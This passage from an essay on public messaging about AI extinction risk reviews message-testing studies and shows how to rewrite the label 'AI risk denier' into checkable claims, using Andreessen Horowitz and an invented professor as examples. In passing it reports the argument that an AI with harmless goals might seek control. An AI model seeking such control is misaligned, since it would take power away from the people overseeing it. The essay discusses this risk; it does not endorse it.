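This was not a randomised experiment. The script changed in other ways between the rounds, for instance by acknowledging that the risk sounded like science fiction, and Engagious gives no figures for the effect. The opposing script also contained what Engagious calls "weak arguments", so the groups did not hear a good case for the other side. The result still makes sense, because investigators have documented the attack, while listeners have to trust Altman to believe his warning.

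In the first round, participants favoured all six proposed policies, including compulsory incident reports and an emergency "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. Some people who doubt the risk of extinction may therefore already support the same policies as those who fear it, which is a practical reason not to spend much effort on labelling them.

A larger study suggests that extinction is a poor subject for recruiting activists. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, showed 1,063 Americans 18 messages about AI, four at a time, and asked which would do most and least to make them act. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about extinction did worst. The researchers offer several explanations, including that people avoid thinking about death and that nothing in their lives resembles an AI takeover.

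The method ranked messages against one another, so one subject had to come last even if every message was persuasive. It also measured what people said would move them, not what they did. Trippenbach and colleagues are campaigners, and they ran the survey before the Hugging Face attack gave people a recent example to think about.

The claim that people reject messages about extinction is also hard to reconcile with Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, in which headlines about AI catastrophe made readers more worried about it. Both results can be true if extinction messages inform people without making them want to sign a petition.

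Trippenbach and colleagues propose mobilising people around everyday concerns to create demand for rules that would also reduce the larger risks. This approach is honest if the campaign says what the rules are for. A group that talked only about jobs while working mainly to prevent extinction would be hiding its own interest, and the results from Barnes and colleagues suggest how badly people might react if they found out.

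A talk or debate may change more minds than a short message, but the evidence is weak. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the Harvard audience's median estimate rose to 70% after a talk, a two-sided conversation and questions. Only 89 people completed both surveys, all had chosen to attend, and there was no comparison group. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes an informal survey of how Americans react to different arguments for AI risk. Its organisers repeated it several times because they found the results so confusing.

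### Rewriting "X is an AI risk denier"

The sentence "X is an AI risk denier" gives readers nothing to check. A more useful version states what X claimed, the evidence against it, any misleading tactic X used and any interest X has in the matter. The table does this for Andreessen Horowitz's assurance about "black boxes" and for an invented academic, Professor X. The professor's reason comes from the counterarguments in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, a page on the AI Impacts wiki.

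| | Andreessen Horowitz | Professor X |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Recent advances had solved the "black box" problem | The chance of AI causing human extinction is close to zero, because it is unclear that AI systems will tend to have bad goals |
| Evidence against it | Researchers could interpret only small pieces of some models | The median AI researcher in a large survey said 5%, though answers ranged widely |
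| Tactic | Presenting an unsolved problem as solved, to answer an argument for safety rules | None |
| Interest | The firm invests in AI companies | None known |

In a newspaper, the first column might become:

In 2023 Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies, told a House of Lords committee that recent advances had solved the "black box" problem. The firm used this claim to answer an argument for safety rules. Researchers could in fact interpret only small pieces of some AI models, and a partner at the firm later conceded that the claim was false.

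Every sentence in this passage describes what the firm said or did, or the state of the research, so a reader can check it and the firm can reply. The passage does not say that the firm lied, because nobody has shown what its staff believed at the time.

The second column might become:

> Professor X thinks the chance of AI causing human extinction is close to zero, because it is unclear that AI systems will tend to have bad goals. In a 2023 survey, the median AI researcher put the chance of extinction or a similar disaster at 5%, though answers ranged widely. Some researchers argue that even a system with harmless goals might seek control to achieve them.

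This passage reports a disagreement and gives each side's reason without accusing anyone, and Professor X could read it without feeling insulted. The rows for tactic and interest are gone because there was nothing to put in them. A journalist should not add that there is "no evidence" of industry funding, since readers may wonder why the journalist was looking for it.

The rewriting would change if Professor X said something false. If the professor claimed that no serious AI researcher worries about extinction, the journalist could correct that claim with the same survey, but the professor's own estimate would still be a matter of opinion.

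These passages are too long for a headline or a social media post, but the first can be shortened to: "Andreessen Horowitz said the 'black box' problem was solved. It wasn't." Leaving out the tactic and the interest may weaken it only slightly. Schmid and Betsch found no clear benefit from exposing a tactic as well as correcting the facts, and in the experiments by Barnes and colleagues, an accusation of fraud did no more damage than a plain description of an error in the research. Nobody has tested either rewriting against the word "denier", but readers of the short version at least learn what was false.

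The same method works for exaggerated warnings. A critic of the treaty proposal can say the survey it cites does not show "a broad consensus" about misaligned AI, without calling anyone a doomer.
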